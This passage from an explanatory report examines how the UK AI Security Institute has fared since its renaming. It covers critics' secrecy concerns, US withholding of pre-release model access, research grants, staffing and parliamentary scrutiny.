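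Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, doubted that the change would even improve security. Armed forces were starting to use frontier models, which attackers can exploit and which may reveal sensitive training data. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, she warned against superficial testing that gives these systems "a clean chit before they are ready". She wanted the testers insulated from industry partnerships.

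She had good reason to raise the subject, because on the day of the renaming Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its model, Claude, in public services. A different unit in his department had negotiated it, but Kyle was now responsible both for testing Anthropic's models and for finding uses for them. AISI's published results don't suggest that it goes easy on its partners, but any tests for military use would probably be secret, so outsiders couldn't check those.

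### How far can ministers steer an institute?

Kyle also put pressure on the Alan Turing Institute, which is publicly funded but not part of a government department. Its staff alleged that he had threatened to withdraw its funding unless it did more defence research. In August 2025 the institute agreed to "step up" that work, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025).

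Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, complained in Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* that a focus on defence could serve as cover for the Turing Institute's wider failures, though he did not think the focus was "inherently problematic". AISI has less protection than the Turing Institute because it is part of the government, and Kyle redefined its purpose in a speech.

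The best evidence for the critics' fears about secrecy comes from the United States. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director still refused to hand over key documents.

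By November 2026, CAISSI had also stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The security framing only partly explains this. The American institute's official purpose is standards and innovation, yet it became more secretive than AISI, which has "security" in its name and published more about individual models in 2026 than before. White House control seems a better explanation than the name. Still, national security gives officials a ready reason to refuse requests for documents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that nobody should have to accept the outputs of AI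 on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", but an unpublished testing framework leaves the public with little besides that faith.

### Researchers, staff and campaigners

Nobody appears to have surveyed researchers about AISI before and after the renaming. Birtwistle, Dudfield, Khlaaf and Bhatti were commenting on an announcement, so their statements can't show whether they or anyone else later trusted the institute less.

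Researchers' later behaviour is slightly better evidence. In February 2026 AISI announced grants for 60 projects on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. New partners had joined the programme, bringing its funding to £27 million. AISI also awarded 20 grants in April 2025 for research on protecting society from AI's risks, but it had invited those applications the previous October, under its old name.

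Many academics are evidently willing to take AISI's money, but that does not prove they trust it, because researchers need grants and may accept them from funders they have doubts about. It is also unclear how many applied. The people most likely to feel let down by the new remit, such as those who study discrimination, had little reason to apply for an alignment grant.

The institute has had no obvious trouble hiring. Its technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024. By October 2026 it had more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The two counts may not cover the same jobs, and good funding attracts staff whatever an institute is called. It is unclear whether anyone left because of the turn to security.

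Some campaigners who worry about the most extreme risks still speak well of AISI. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a supporter of an international ban on superintelligence praised AISI's "cutting edge research" and said the institute had inspired similar ones abroad. These campaigners lost little in the renaming because Kyle kept the risk they care about most, while Birtwistle lost the subject he cared about. People may therefore judge the change more by whether AISI still works on their problem than by how they feel about the security services.

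### Which companies let AISI test their models?

AI companies can refuse to give the institute access to their models, so access is the clearest sign of how much they trust it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on the day of the renaming to continue working closely with AISI. This lasted until September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. A government spokesperson pointed out in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* that OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release the previous week.

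The reason came out later that month. The White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who told Politico this was "because they're American companies". The official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had said it was working with the US government to give more organisations access, including some abroad.

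This weakens the claim that a security remit brings access, though it does not suggest that Anthropic had lost faith in AISI's testers. If powerful models are a matter of national security, the American government has a reason to see them first and to decide which allies may see them next. It would probably have reached that view whatever Britain called its institute, but the new name did not protect AISI. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models.

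On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would keep its early access after all, which the *Telegraph* reported he had lobbied for. He was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models. When asked whether the deal would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Even an agency that trusts AISI completely could lose a White House argument over AISI's access.

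### Parliament, ministers and the public

Ministers have confidence in the institute. In April 2026 they cited its findings on Mythos in an open letter to business leaders, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Richard Horne of the NCSC published his own letter in the *Financial Times* around the same time. Narayan now attends Cabinet and wants AISI to help shape international technical standards when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

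Members of Parliament have been more critical, though not about the name. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, questioned Burnham about the missing Mythos test, and the Business and Trade Committee complained about how long AISI took to arrange a meeting. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in the parliamentary magazine *The House*, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. By then the debate had shifted from which risks AISI should study to whether it has enough power to act on them.

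Both sides have claimed public support. Kyle told Onwurah that the new name brought AISI "into line with public expectations", but cited no poll. Birtwistle said the narrower focus was "out of step with what the public wants and expects", and the published versions of his statement give no figures either. There appears to be no poll on whether people trust AISI, let alone on whether that trust has changed since 2025. A pollster could cheaply test the effect of the name by describing the same institute to two groups, calling it the AI Safety Institute for one and the AI Security Institute for the other. This would measure only first impressions.

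### Has anyone suggested copying the NCSC?

There seems to be no published proposal to model an AI institute on the NCSC, and no detailed argument against doing so. The closest is from the MPs' hearing of July 2025, where the chair, Liam Byrne, raised the NCSC as a possible model for handling economic security, according to Beyond the Vote. The idea has some appeal because economic security also requires the government to share warnings with companies that own most of what needs protecting. But Byrne was not talking about testing AI models. Kyle wanted AISI to build on the NCSC's expertise, but did not suggest that it adopt the same structure.

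In his October speech, Narayan compared AISI's staff to the codebreakers of Bletchley Park. He also described the factory inspectorate, set up in 1833 with four inspectors because Parliament's earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without enforcement. That example suggests a regulator, which the NCSC has never wanted to be and AISI lacks the powers to become. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary".
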